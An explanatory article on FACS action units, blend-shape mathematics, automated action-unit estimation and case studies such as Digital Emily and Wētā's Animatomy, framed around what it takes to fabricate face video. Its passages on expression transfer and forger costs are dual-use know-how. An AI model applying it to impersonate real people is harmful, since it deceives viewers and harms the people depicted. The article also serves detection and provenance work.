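# Facial action units and blend shapes in deepfake production

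## Action units, blend shapes and the main kinds of fabricated face video

An action unit is one small visible movement of the face, such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the lip corners. A blend shape is a stored deformation of a three-dimensional digital face, which an animator adds to the resting face in a chosen amount. In film and game studios, a modeller often makes a blend shape for each action unit, and an animator mixes the shapes into expressions. Deepfakes are fabricated videos that show real people doing or saying things they never did. To make one, someone has to get a particular person's face to move in a particular way, a problem computer animators have worked on since the 1970s.

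### The Facial Action Coding System

Animators commonly take their list of movements from the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978 for measuring faces in research. In *The History of the Facial Action Coding System (FACS)*, Ekman traces the system to a meeting with an anthropologist, Wade Seaford, who showed him a movement missing from a scoring technique he had already published. Ekman decided that a complete list would have to start from the muscles. Most anatomy books of the day were little help, because they showed where muscles lay in dissected bodies, not how they changed a living face. The French neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne was an exception. In 1862 he had published photographs of faces whose muscles he stimulated with electrodes.

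For more than a year, Ekman and Friesen sat in front of cameras and tried to contract their facial muscles one at a time. When they could not tell which muscle had moved, Ekman had a needle put into his face to stimulate the muscle electrically. They identified a little over 40 action units, then worked through more than 300 pairs and went on to combinations of six.

The Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö had used the same method before them for his book *Man's Face and Mimic Language* (1969). How much FACS owes him is not entirely clear. Ekman recalls that he heard of Hjortsjö only when the cataloguing was about half done, and that the book corroborated the results so far but was incomplete. Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System* page, however, credits Hjortsjö with groundwork that Ekman and Friesen built on. Ekman, Friesen and Joseph Hager revised the manual in 2002, and coders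 still use that edition.

Each action unit (AU) has a number and describes what one muscle, or a few muscles acting together, does to the surface of the face. In AU1, the inner part of the forehead muscle lifts the inner corners of the eyebrows. AU4 draws the brows down and together, AU5 raises the upper eyelids, and AU26 drops the jaw. AU12 pulls the lip corners up and outward, which is the main movement of a smile. Erika Rosenberg, who trains FACS coders and has edited a book on the system with Ekman, insists in *FACS Background* that coders record movements, not emotions. They record a smile that also lifts the cheeks as 6+12, whether or not the person is happy.

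Coders add a letter for strength: A for a trace of the movement, B for slight, C for marked, D for severe and E for the maximum. Under the criteria in UC San Diego's *FACS Visual Reference*, a B for AU4 requires the brows to come down slightly or draw together slightly. A C requires both, with at least one marked. A D requires both, with at least one severe, and an E requires one of them to reach its maximum. The maximum depends on the person. An E for AU5 means an eyelid raised as high as that person can raise it, so an E on one face may be a smaller movement in millimetres than a D on another. The letters are only ranks, and FACS does not define a C as half of an E, so they don't give an animator the number needed to set a slider to 0.5.

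Learning FACS takes 50 to 100 hours, the Paul Ekman Group estimates. Fully scoring one minute of video takes 50 to 60 minutes according to Ekman, and about 100 on average according to Rosenberg. Despite the time required, animation studios including Pixar, Disney and Industrial Light & Magic have studied FACS. Studios mostly want its list of movements that a digital face should be able to make.

### How blend shapes work

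A digital face is a mesh, thousands of points in space joined into small triangles. A computer can store it as one long list of coordinates, so a mesh of 10,000 points takes 30,000 numbers. Call the list for the resting face b₀. A modeller makes further copies of the mesh, b₁, b₂ and so on, each with one expression at full strength. Every copy keeps the same points in the same order, so subtracting b₀ from bₖ gives the distance and direction that each point travels between rest and expression k. Lewis, Anjyo and colleagues (2014), in *Practice and Theory of Blendshape Facial Models*, write the mixture as

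f = b₀ + Σ wₖ(bₖ − b₀)

where f is the finished face and the weight wₖ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of expression k goes into it.

The arithmetic is easy to follow for a single point. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lip corner rests at (30, −20, 0) millimetres: 30 to the side of the face's midline, 20 below a reference point, and level with it in depth. At full strength a smile shape moves the corner by (6, 4, −2), which is outward, up and a little back. A jaw-drop shape moves it by (0, −10, −1). The animator sets the smile to 0.5 and the jaw to 0.3:

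(30, −20, 0) + 0.5 × (6, 4, −2) + 0.3 × (0, −10, −1) = (33, −21, −1.3)

The smile lifts the corner of the mouth by 2 mm and the jaw pulls it down by 3 mm, so the corner ends up 1 mm lower than at rest and 3 mm further out.

Simple addition often goes wrong where two movements pull on the same skin. A modeller who sculpted a closed-mouth smile and a relaxed open jaw has no guarantee that their sum looks like somebody smiling with an open mouth. The usual repair is a corrective shape, an extra offset bᵢⱼ that comes in only when shapes i and j are both active. Its strength is the product of their weights, so the formula gains the term

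wᵢ · wⱼ · bᵢⱼ

If the corrective offset for smile plus jaw drop is (−2, 1, 0), its strength here is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. This adds (−0.3, 0.15, 0) and moves the lip corner about a third of a millimetre, to (32.7, −20.85, −1.3). Lewis and colleagues consider it a weakness of the scheme that the correction reaches only a quarter of its strength when both sliders are at one half, then increases rather suddenly near the top of the range.

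Correctives also account for much of the labour. A professional model may have 100 primary shapes and several hundred correctives, and the character Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings* had 675 shapes in all. Each shape has to work without spoiling the others, which takes many rounds of refinement. Lewis and colleagues estimate that a reasonably detailed model can take a skilled modeller up to a year.

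### The same weights on another face

In the formula, the shapes describe how a face looks and how its surface deforms, while the weights describe what the face is doing at a given moment. The same weights can be applied to another person's shapes.

Suppose a second person has a lip corner at (27, −22, 1), a smile offset of (5, 3, −1) and a jaw-drop offset of (0, −9, −1), all invented values. The weights 0.5 and 0.3 put the corner at (29.5, −23.2, 0.2). It moves out by 2.5 mm and down by 1.2 mm, compared with 3 mm and 1 mm for the first person before correction. Both people now have a half smile with the mouth slightly open, though their faces are still different. Measuring the expression of one person, the driver, and reproducing it on another face is called expression transfer. If the other face belongs to a real person, the target, the result is an impersonation in which the driver can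 make the target appear to smile, frown or mouth words at will.

Research on avatars uses the same procedure for harmless purposes. For *Individual’s Social Perception of Virtual Avatars Embodied with Their Habitual Facial Expressions* (2021), researchers filmed participants and used software to estimate the intensity of their action units. They gave ready-made male and female avatars blend shapes for those units, so that an avatar could reproduce a participant's habitual expressions.

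Transfer needs shapes for the target's face, but these can be made without scanning the target in dozens of expressions. Lewis and colleagues describe a technique called deformation transfer, which starts from a complete set of shapes for one face and only the neutral shape of the target's face. For each small triangle of the mesh, the software calculates how the triangle stretches and turns when the first face goes from rest to an expression such as a smile. It then finds the smile on the target's face whose triangles come closest to the same stretching and turning. A modeller can improve the result with a few example expressions of the target. Without them, the result is the first person's smile fitted to the target's proportions, and somebody who knows the target well might notice. Later methods get the driver's weights by fitting them to ordinary video.

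An action unit's name in animation software is nearly always an animator's convention. A slider labelled "AU12" moves whatever the modeller sculpted for it, and trained FACS coders have seldom checked whether the result would count as AU12 on a real face. Cosker, Krumhuber and Hilton (2010) made this complaint in *A FACS validated 3D human facial model* about the FACS-based models then used in films and perception research. The visual-effects company Wētā FX later stopped basing its faces on action units, for anatomical reasons.

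The same three researchers built a model from moving 3D scans and had FACS experts validate it independently. They used it to test another limitation. Increasing a blend shape's weight moves every point of the face in a straight line, while real skin moves along curves. Cosker, Krumhuber and Hilton (2010), in *Perception of linear and nonlinear motion properties*, report a significant overall advantage for captured movement over straight-line movement. The advantage depended on the action and the phase of the movement, and some actions did not need the curved version. Production software can reduce the problem with intermediate shapes partway along a slider, and modellers often use rotation for the jaw.

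Validated action unit data is scarce because people have to perform the movements and code them. For *A FACS valid 3D dynamic action unit database*, Cosker, Krumhuber and Hilton collected 519 sequences from ten people, and certified experts coded the peak frame of each sequence by hand.

### Estimating action units from video

Software can now do a rough version of the coder's job. The best-known free tool is OpenFace, which Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues describe in *OpenFace 2.0* (2018). It finds the face in a video frame and places 68 landmarks along the brows, eyelids, nose, lips and jaw. It rotates and scales the face to a standard 112-by-112-pixel image and measures, patch by patch, how strongly the brightness changes in each direction, which picks up creases and bulges that the landmarks miss. A statistical model, trained on video that human coders have scored, turns these measurements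 and the landmark positions into an intensity for each action unit.

People's resting faces differ, so someone with naturally low brows could be misread as permanently frowning. To avoid this, OpenFace 2.0 subtracts the median of the person's measurements over the video before it estimates action units. It then adjusts the estimates by subtracting a value from the low end of that person's range. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* (2026), a health study that used the tool, describes it as reporting whether each of 18 action units is present and rating the intensity of 17 of them from 0 to 5.

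Its accuracy varies widely between movements. Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared its intensity estimates with those of human coders on DISFA, a standard collection of coded video, using people who were not in the model's training data. The average correlation over 12 action units was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell in exact proportion. The correlation was 0.85 for AU12, the smile movement, 0.39 for AU15, which pulls the lip corners down, and 0.22 for AU20, which stretches the lips sideways.

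The successor, *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), uses neural networks throughout, with one network trained on several tasks at once, including estimating gaze direction and recognising emotions. For action units, the network computes a separate description of each unit, then adjusts it using the units that resemble it on that particular face. Hu and colleagues tested whether the network detects a movement at all, using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and drops for both missed movements and false alarms. OpenFace 3.0 scored 60 on DISFA and 62 on a second collection, BP4D, against 50 and 53 for OpenFace 2.0. A variant that did better on gaze and emotion scored 59 on both collections. The best specialised models scored 66 on both, so they also make many errors.

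*Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems* (2021), an independent comparison, reached a similar conclusion after testing OpenFace, another open-source tool called AFAR and the commercial FaceReader on several collections of video. All three beat chance. The two open-source tools scored higher overall but, unlike FaceReader, had trouble with AU14, the tightening that dimples the cheeks. Accuracy was still not good enough for some movements and settings.

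Software codes action units much faster than people do. OpenFace 3.0 needs 38 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, so it takes about 57 seconds to process a minute of video at 25 frames a second. A human coder would need an hour or more. The software's errors are tolerable in animation, since an animator who notices a missing lip stretch can add it by hand. They matter more when action units are used to detect fakes, because an unreliable estimate of AU20, the lip stretcher, is weak evidence about how a person stretches their lips.

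### Four kinds of fabricated face video

Fabricated face videos differ in what the maker starts from, and in whose facial movement the viewer ends up watching.

In a face swap, the maker takes a video of one person, often an actor, and replaces that person's face with the target's. The new face has the target's features but follows the original person's movements, including the timing of blinks. The body, hair and surroundings usually stay as they were in the original video.

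A reenactment takes the target's own face from a photograph or existing video and makes it follow the recorded movements of a driver. The viewer again sees somebody else's facial movement, though the hair, clothes and background can all be authentic.

A lip-sync fake alters only the mouth and the area around it in real footage of the target, to match a new soundtrack that may imitate the target's voice. Software typically works out the mouth movements from the sound. The movements of the brows, eyes and head come from the original footage, in which the target was talking about something else.

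In a fully generated video, a generative model produces the whole picture from a written description, a photograph of the target, a sound recording or some combination of these, rather than altering footage of a real scene. The model composes the facial movement from patterns in its training videos, not from one person's performance. If the maker also supplies a driver's performance for the model to follow, the movement comes from the driver, and the result is a reenactment even though the whole picture is generated.

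Explicit control over expression is more useful for some of the four kinds of video than for others. A face swap takes its expressions from the actor's performance, so its maker doesn't need sliders. The purpose of a reenactment is to transfer expression, and blend-shape weights are an obvious way to do that. For lip-sync and fully generated video, weights are one possible control among several. A neural network can also learn its own numerical description of movement, without anatomical labels.

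### What a fake costs to make

Action units and blend shapes help a forger if they make convincing fabricated video of real people easier to produce than other methods do. Methods differ in how much money they require, but also in footage of the target (hours of it or a single photograph), equipment (a scanning stage or a phone) and labour (a team of artists or one patient amateur). They also differ in how much control they give the user over the result. The comparison matters for defence too, both for detecting fakes and for provenance, the keeping of records that show where a video came from.

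Fabricating video of a person involves a one-time set-up cost to make their face controllable and a per-clip cost for each video after that. If set-up costs S and each clip costs c, then n clips cost S/n + c apiece. If set-up takes a modeller a year, that comes to about a week of work per clip over fifty clips, which a film studio can absorb. A fraudster who wants a single thirty-second clip has to cover the whole year, unless somebody else has already paid for it.

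## Digital Emily: what a photorealistic face cost in 2008

In 2008 the animation company Image Metrics and the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies built a digital copy of the face of Emily O'Brien, an actress from the American soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, and laid it over her real face in a short video. They called the project Digital Emily. They built the blend shapes from scans of O'Brien and published how long each stage took.

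Alexander, Rogers and colleagues write in *Creating a Photoreal Digital Actor* that viewers generally accepted the result as a real face. They base this on how the clip was received, not on a viewing experiment. Image Metrics made the clip for its stand at a computer graphics conference. In *The Digital Emily Project*, they quote the trade columnist Peter Plantec, who called Digital Emily the first animated human to get past all his "subconscious warnings".

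### Filming and scanning

O'Brien first sat on an informal studio set and talked about Image Metrics' animation process while two high-definition cameras filmed her. One faced her straight on and recorded the footage used to measure her expressions. The other filmed the footage viewers would see, from a three-quarter angle. The crew also photographed the lighting around her so they could light the digital face the same way.

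On 24 March 2008 O'Brien spent about 90 minutes in Light Stage 5, a spherical frame that surrounds the sitter with 156 white LED lamps. Image Metrics had planned 33 expressions based loosely on FACS. Many combined movements in different parts of the face, such as a raised brow and a raised chin, which shortened the session. Two expressions needed views from both sides, which brought the total to 37 scans. For each scan, a pair of digital still cameras took 15 photographs in under three seconds, and she had to hold the expression without moving.

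The photographs separated the skin's colour from its shine. Filters on the lamps polarised the light, so its waves vibrated in a single direction. Light that bounces off the skin's surface stays polarised, while light that enters the skin, scatters and comes out again does not. A filter on the camera blocked the polarised light and let through only scattered light, which carries the skin's colour. Turning the filter by 90 degrees let the shine through as well. Subtracting the first image from the second left only the shine.

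The shine also revealed the fine shape of the skin, because each patch of skin acts as a tiny mirror. The operators set the lamps to a gradient, from full brightness at the top of the sphere to half at the equator and off at the bottom. A patch that looked half as bright under the gradient as under full light was reflecting lamps at the equator. Two more gradients, left to right and front to back, gave the full direction of the reflected lamps, and the skin faced halfway between that direction and the direction of the camera. Software added this detail to a smoother 3D scan, made by projecting coloured stripes onto the face. The finished meshes were accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, fine enough to show pores.

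### Turning the scans into controls

Each scan had about three million polygons, and the points in one scan did not correspond to those in another. Blend shapes require matching points, so the artists made a single 4,000-polygon mesh from the neutral scan and reshaped it to match each of the other expressions.

They guided the bending with 40 small dots, which they had drawn on O'Brien's face with a make-up pencil before the session. An artist marked the dots by hand in each scan, and software used them to calculate where the other points of the mesh had moved. Image Metrics had planned to use the scans only as reference for sculpting, but the dots made the scans far more useful by showing how the skin slides across the face as well as the shape it ends up in.

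The artists then removed any movement that did not belong to a shape, such as movement of the whole head or the jaw. For instance, O'Brien had sucked in her lips with her jaw slightly open because this left more of her lips visible to the cameras. The artists closed the jaw again by adding the jaw-drop shape with a negative weight. Otherwise, an animator who used the lip-suck and jaw-drop sliders together would have opened the jaw too far.

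This left about 30 shapes, many of which moved too much of the face at once. To divide the brow raise into left, centre and right, an artist painted three maps that gave every point of the mesh a share in each region. The three shares add up to 1. In an example with invented figures, a point on the brow rises 5 mm in the full shape and has a share of 0.4 in the left region and 0.6 in the centre. The left slider alone raises it 2 mm, the centre slider alone 3 mm, and both together the original 5 mm. Splitting turned the 30 shapes into about 75. The three brow controls roughly follow the brow-raising units in FACS. Animators worked many of the controls by pulling arrows that pointed in the direction a muscle pulls.

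A mesh of 4,000 polygons is too coarse to show wrinkles, so the artists added them back with displacement maps, images that set how far each spot on the surface moves in or out. The same weight that raised the brow also brought in the forehead wrinkles. Pores came only from the neutral scan, because the scans did not line up at that scale and two sets of pores would have appeared side by side. According to fxguide's *The art of digital faces at ICT*, this was forgivable because of the camera's distance and O'Brien's make-up.

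The scans did not help with the eyes, which artists had to model and rig by hand. They scanned a plaster cast of O'Brien's teeth after finding a generic set much less believable.

### Animation, lighting and compositing

Image Metrics animated the face from the straight-on video. An animator picked a few frames and adjusted the digital face until its expression matched O'Brien's. Software used these examples to predict the pose in all the other frames, and the animator added more examples wherever the prediction was poor. The animator judged whether an expression conveyed the right feeling, while the software handled the timing, which is slow and difficult to do by hand.

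The team also had to align the digital face with O'Brien's moving head in the three-quarter footage. An error of even a pixel could make the face seem to float. They positioned the face by hand in several frames, used software to fill in its position in the frames between, and corrected the result until they saw no more faults.

A rendering artist spent about three months refining the look of the skin, which included simulating how light scatters beneath its surface. In compositing, the team softened edges such as the line between eyelid and eyeball, and cut out O'Brien's fingers frame by frame whenever they passed in front of her face. Her ears, hair, neck and body came from the real footage.

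### Seven person-months of work

Alexander and colleagues list the time and staff for five stages. The last two columns below convert their figures, assuming eight-hour days and 21 working days a month.

| Stage | Published effort | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 1.5 hours, 3 technicians | 0.6 | under 1% |
| Processing 37 scans | 10 days, 1 artist | 10 | 6% |
| Building the rig | 3 months, 1 artist | 63 | 40% |
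| Animating 90 seconds | 2 weeks, 2 animators | 20 | 13% |
| Rendering and compositing | 3 months, 1 artist | 63 | 40% |
| Total | | about 157 | |

The total of a little over seven person-months is probably too low. The list omits a specialist who matched the face to the footage, an additional modeller and a director of photography, all of whom appear in the project's credits. It includes one rigging artist, but Alexander and colleagues mention a small team of them who cleaned up the shapes, and fxguide puts the rigging at nearly four months. The figures also leave out the years of research behind the light stage and the animation software. On the other hand, the team developed many of its tools during the project and expected a second face to need significantly less work.

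The team had to do the scanning, processing and rigging only once, which took about 74 person-days. They would have had to repeat the animation for each new clip, along with some of the rendering and compositing. They could have reused the skin settings in another video, but would have had to match the lighting and blend the edges again. A second 90-second clip of O'Brien would therefore have taken between 20 and 83 person-days, not counting the filming.

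O'Brien's face took about three and a half months from scan to finished rig, which was quick for the time. Lewis and colleagues say a hand-made one can take a year. The project was also much smaller than a film production. For *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008), the effects studio Digital Domain gave Brad Pitt a digital head that looked up to 80 years old, and Alexander and colleagues repeat an estimate of more than 200 person-years for the character. They cite *What's Old is New Again* (Computer Graphics World, 2009), in which Barbara Robertson reports that 155 artists worked on the film at its peak, most of them for a year and a half. If all of them had stayed that long, the total would be about 230 person-years, so the estimate is plausible.

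The digital head appears in 325 shots averaging 100 frames, or about 23 minutes of film. That is nearly nine person-years per finished minute, against five person-months for Digital Emily. Much of the difference comes from what each team attempted. O'Brien sat indoors under one set of lights, and the team replaced only the front of her face. Digital Domain made a whole head with hair, at three different ages, and placed it on moving actors in settings from a dim old people's home to a tugboat in a storm. Some shots went through more than 100 versions.

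### What action units contributed

The makers of Digital Emily used FACS as a checklist of expressions to scan. It also influenced how they divided the rig into controls, and separate, recognisable controls make it easier for an animator to match a frame of video. Rigging and animation together took about 53% of the recorded labour, but action units didn't make all of that work easier. Alexander and colleagues say that much of the project's effort went into matching the scans to one another, which any scan-based face would have required.

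The benefit is clearer in *Benjamin Button*. Pitt spent two days in special make-up in front of 28 cameras, performing FACS movements one at a time as far as he could. Digital Domain needed nine months to build the results into rigs. Eight animators were then enough for the whole performance, while 21 people worked on tracking the actors' heads. Steve Preeg, who supervised the character, told Computer Graphics World that the animators were "turning on bits of Brad" rather than sculpting a face.

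The skin looked real because of the polarised photographs, the simulation of scattered light and the record of the lighting on set. Action units played no part in this. An earlier Disney experiment, the Human Face Project, followed an actor's performance remarkably closely, by Alexander and colleagues' account, but the face was less convincing because its makers had not simulated the translucency of skin. Somebody who wanted to fake a video in 2008 could have had a perfect set of action-unit controls and still have needed months of work on the skin.

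### A subject who cooperated

O'Brien held still for 37 scans, let the crew draw on her face, provided a cast of her teeth and performed for a camera placed to suit the software. The target of a deepfake does none of this. A forger might find hours of a politician's speeches online, but ordinary footage doesn't separate colour from shine and seldom shows every expression in the same light. The institute's Vision and Graphics Lab sells light-stage scanning and has supplied face data for many films, including the *Avatar* series, but a forger couldn't buy a scan of the politician unless the politician came to the light stage.

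O'Brien's own performance drove her digital face, so it reproduced her habits and timing. Digital Domain found this essential with Pitt, whose character did not come across as him without his timing. In 2007 the studio had made commercials with a digital version of the late popcorn seller Orville Redenbacher. Eric Barba, its visual effects supervisor, told fxguide that the commercials got a cool reception, partly because the team had to combine one person's voice with the face and body of other actors. A forger who drives a target's face with somebody else's performance has the same difficulty.

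The rig gave the animators enough control to create expressions O'Brien had not performed that day, though the demonstration only reproduced the ones she had. She later sat for new scans at higher resolution, and Animation World Network reported that the resulting model, skin textures and shader were released free for non-commercial use. The release spares people who want to animate O'Brien's face much of the set-up work.

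### Digital Ira

In 2013 the same institute and the games company Activision made Digital Ira, a digital head of the researcher Ari Shapiro. In *Digital Ira*, Alexander, Fyffe and colleagues (2013) set out to remove several of Emily's limits. Viewers could see the whole head from any angle, in any lighting and in tight close-up. A two-year-old graphics card drew it at 180 frames per second, whereas every frame of Emily had needed slow rendering in advance.

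Most of the savings came from automation. *Digital Ira and Beyond* (Alexander, Fyffe and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that matches scans without dots on the face. The user clicks on a few landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and the software uses the skin's natural texture to align the rest, down to individual pores in most areas. The team could now process 30 expressions in a week.

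To animate the head, software compared each frame of video with the scans one facial region at a time, because the same mouth movement can occur with raised or lowered brows. It then calculated how much of each scan to use in each region. Eight of the 30 scans were enough for Shapiro's lines, and no animator had to set example poses. fxguide reports that when Shapiro recorded new lines, the team could animate the digital head speaking them within a few hours, compared with two weeks of animation for Emily's 90 seconds. Shapiro still had to sit in a light stage for the 30 expressions, and an artist had to prepare the mesh.

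## Animatomy: why Wētā FX stopped using action units as its basis

The New Zealand visual-effects studio Wētā FX helped to establish FACS in film, using and refining FACS-based faces for nearly two decades, starting with Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*. For James Cameron's *Avatar: The Way of Water* (2022), it replaced them with a system whose controls are muscle lengths. *Animatomy* (Choi, Eom and colleagues, 2022) describes the new system, which the studio also calls the Anatomically Plausible Facial System.

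Wētā had tried hard to make action units work. For *Gemini Man* (2019), it trained a neural network to turn the positions of markers on an actor's face into weights for FACS shapes. *FDLS* (Ma, Ghifary and colleagues, 2022) reports that many performances then needed little or no manual correction. But Stuart Adcock, the studio's facial motion supervisor, says in befores & afters' *Going deep on muscle strains* (2023) that some combinations of shapes still looked wrong. The fault was in the shapes, so measuring the actor more accurately could not fix it, and animators had to avoid those combinations or ask the modellers for repairs.

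### Four complaints

Choi and colleagues cite problems with muscle separation, coverage, opposition and redundancy. They say little more about them, but other accounts of FACS and of blend-shape rigs give examples.

Muscle separation is a problem because action units and muscles do not match one to one. AU20, the lip stretcher, combines the risorius in the cheek with the platysma, a sheet of muscle that runs down the neck. Conversely, the frontalis, a single forehead muscle, can raise one brow, wrinkle the whole forehead or wrinkle only its centre, as *Generating 3D models from sketches of human faces using a combined approach* (2026) points out. Some units, such as AU19 (sticking out the tongue), involve no facial muscle.

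Joe Letteri, Wētā's senior visual effects supervisor, objected mainly that FACS doesn't cover speech. "There is no dialogue encoded in FACS," he says in fxguide's *Joe Letteri discusses Wētā FX’s new facial pipeline on Avatar 2*, and dialogue is most of what the studio animates. He also calls FACS an emotion-based system, which is unfair because it includes movements that people use in speech, such as dropping the jaw. But a set of poses doesn't show an animator how a mouth moves from one to the next. Straight-line movement between poses looks "rubbery", in Letteri's word, and a closing eyelid needs intermediate shapes to follow the curve of the eyeball.

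Speech also uses only a small part of each shape's range. Mike Cozens, animation supervisor on *Alita: Battle Angel* (2019), told fxguide that the changes that mattered were between 0.1% and 0.5% of a full FACS pose. At those percentages, a lip corner that travels 7.5 mm in a full smile would move less than 0.04 mm, which no viewer could see, so he may have meant tenths of the slider's range, not tenths of a percent. Either way, Wētā had sculpted the extremes carefully and knew much less about the small movements near rest.

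Opposition occurs when two units pull the same skin in different directions. A worried person often combines AU1 with AU4. Suppose, with invented figures, that AU1 raises a point on the inner brow by 5 mm, and that AU4 lowers it by 5 mm and moves it 3 mm towards the nose. With both sliders at 1, adding the two movements leaves the point at its resting height, 3 mm closer to the nose. On a real worried face, the inner brows are usually raised as well as drawn together, so a modeller has to sculpt that combination separately.

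Redundancy means that several controls have overlapping effects. In *Reducing Blendshape Interference by Selected Motion Attenuation*, Lewis, Mooser and colleagues give the example of three shapes that all move the corner of the mouth: one for a smile, one for raising the mouth corner and one for the vowel "A". An animator who has placed the corner with one slider may have to readjust it after using another. In a second example, arching a brow moves eyelids that the animator had already half closed. A rig with 100 shapes has 4,950 pairs that could interfere.

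### How Gollum came to have hundreds of shapes

Modellers repair bad combinations with corrective shapes, and the number of possible correctives grows much faster than the number of controls. A rig with n controls has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Gollum's animators had 64 controls, which gives 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Modellers correct only the combinations that look wrong, but even a small fraction of these means hundreds of shapes.

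Sources disagree on how many blend shapes Gollum had. Lewis and colleagues give 675, based on articles from 2003. Choi and colleagues give 946, citing a 2004 talk by Bay Raitt, who led the work on Gollum's face. Kane (2004), in *Postcard from GDC 2004*, reported 935 from a talk Raitt gave that year. The rig may have grown between the second film and the third, or people may have counted different things. If 946 is right and all the shapes beyond the original 64 were correctives, correctives made up 93% of the total. The software switched them on automatically, so animators never saw them as sliders, but someone still had to make them. Lewis, Mooser and colleagues say the team sculpted more than 10,000 shapes on the way to the final model.

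### Muscle curves and strain

To replace action units, Choi and colleagues returned to the work of Hjortsjö, the anatomist whose catalogue of facial movements came before FACS. They run 178 curves through the soft tissue of a digital face. Singh, in *Expressive Facial Modeling and Animation*, counts 108 that follow strands of muscle and 70 "pseudo muscles". Choi and colleagues say that curves running across the muscle fibres record how the flesh bends and bulges.

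Each curve has one control value, its strain, which is the change in its length relative to its length at rest:

γ = (s − s₀) / s₀

A curve's strain is (s − s₀)/s₀, where s is its current length and s₀ is its length when the face is neutral. Suppose a curve from the cheekbone to the lip corner measures 60 mm at rest and 51 mm in a smile. Its strain is (51 − 60)/60 = −0.15, so it has contracted by 15%. On a larger face where the same curve measures 80 mm at rest, a strain of −0.15 shortens it to 68 mm. Strain has no units, which makes it easy to copy from an actor to an alien with different proportions.

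These lengths are hard to measure inside an actor's face, so Wētā estimates them from moving 3D scans. The actor performs facial actions, emotions and speech in about 80 short clips, totaling roughly 7,000 frames. Technicians fit a digital skull under the scanned skin and divide the flesh between skull and skin into 135,000 tetrahedra. For each frame, software moves the skin to match the scan and calculates how the flesh underneath must stretch. The curves move with the flesh, and their new lengths give the strains.

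In this simulation the skin moves the muscles, the reverse of real life. Wētā had first experimented with simulated muscles that moved the skin. Marco Revelant, a supervisor at the studio, told befores & afters that the team consulted a university department of facial surgery and found that the specialists had no clear idea how the face works either. Klár, Ward and colleagues (2023) say in *Simulation-aided face strain extraction for ML animation systems* that working inward from the skin avoids the need for detailed knowledge of an actor's anatomy. Their simulation treats all the flesh as one uniform material.

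### From strain to skin

To pose a face, the system first turns the jaw and eyeballs and corrects the skin around them. It then adds the effect of the strains:

change in the skin = Σ γᵢEᵢ

Eᵢ lists how far each of the mesh's 85,000 points moves per unit of strain in curve i. If the lip corner's entry in Eᵢ is (−40, −20, 20) mm, an invented value, the strain of −0.15 moves the corner by (6, 3, −3) mm, which is 6 mm outward, 3 mm up and 3 mm back.

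This is the blend-shape formula with strains as the weights. Wētā kept blend shapes and gave up action units as the controls, although magazine articles describe it as having moved away from blend shapes. Software now calculates the shapes from the scans. It adjusts first the shapes and then the strains to fit the scanned skin, and repeats this about ten times. A penalty limits each curve's effect on distant skin, so that a jaw muscle doesn't tug on an eyelid. After these adjustments the strains are no longer exact muscle lengths, and in their supplement Choi and colleagues call the space of strain values "completely artificial".

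An animator could still set 178 strains to a combination no face could produce. A neural network called an autoencoder limits this by compressing the strains into about half as many numbers and then reconstructing them. Because it was trained only on the actor's real expressions, it returns plausible combinations almost unchanged and pulls implausible ones towards something it has learned. Adcock compares posing a face to playing chords, and says Letteri wanted to prevent animators from accidentally playing "bad chords".

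The network also learned to combine movements that animators did not always want together, such as squinting and smiling. Choi and colleagues therefore trained separate networks for the upper and lower face. To make the neutral face pass through unchanged, they also subtracted the networks' error on it.

### How much better it was

Choi and colleagues tested the system on three shots of captured expressions that were not in its training data. They compared it with a FACS solver that mixed 200 shapes chosen from that data, and measured how far each reconstructed face was from the captured one.

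| | Animatomy, average error | FACS, average error | Animatomy, largest error | FACS, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot 1 | 0.378 mm | 0.521 mm | 2.751 mm | 2.794 mm |
| Shot 2 | 0.239 mm | 0.390 mm | 2.096 mm | 2.111 mm |
| Shot 3 | 0.257 mm | 0.490 mm | 2.255 mm | 3.139 mm |

The average error was 27% to 48% lower with Animatomy, but the largest error hardly changed in the first two shots. The test covered only three shots, and a film rig with hundreds of hand-made correctives might have done better than the 200 shapes used here.

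Animatomy also tested different numbers of muscle curves. With fewer than 130, the faces became inaccurate, especially around the mouth, and more than 200 only made the controls more complicated. This explains the choice of 178 but doesn't show that muscles are a better basis than action units, because every version tested used muscle curves.

Four experienced artists said the animation was more faithful to the actors in subtlety and timing than animation from FACS systems, and needed much less repair. They complained that scanning 80 clips takes a lot of a famous actor's time, and that actors are sometimes more expressive on set than in the scanning session, which takes them outside the range the network has learned. Small local changes could also be hard to control. The artists found it harder to build an expression from individual strains than from a library of ready-made poses, so Wētā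 gave them such a library.

The studio used the system for more than 15 characters and over 3,000 facial performances in *The Way of Water*, and kept it for *Avatar: Fire and Ash* (2025). Letteri says in the Motion Picture Association's *How Weta FX Brought the Villainous Ash People to Life* that the changes were minimal and concerned the interface.

### What FACS is still good for

Actors still perform FACS actions for Animatomy's scans. According to Choi and colleagues, FACS actions and emotions together make up half the training data, and speech makes up the other half. The crew uses FACS to decide what to ask for, and the actor gets a definite movement to attempt, much as with Digital Emily. The pose library, which Choi and colleagues compare to FACS controls, restores another advantage of FACS, since "raise the inner brows" is easier to discuss than a dozen strain values.

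A common vocabulary matters even more when studios, software companies and researchers exchange digital faces. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that FACS partly standardised facial rigs. At a 2019 panel reported in ACM SIGGRAPH's *Celebrating 40+ Years of Coding Human Expressions* (2019), specialists from animation and psychology considered FACS a very appropriate way to animate a character and blamed some of its limitations on poor training and quality control. After Wētā's change, Klár and colleagues still called blend-shape rigs the most common approach to facial animation. Modellers often base these rigs on action units.

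### Does a forger need this much accuracy?

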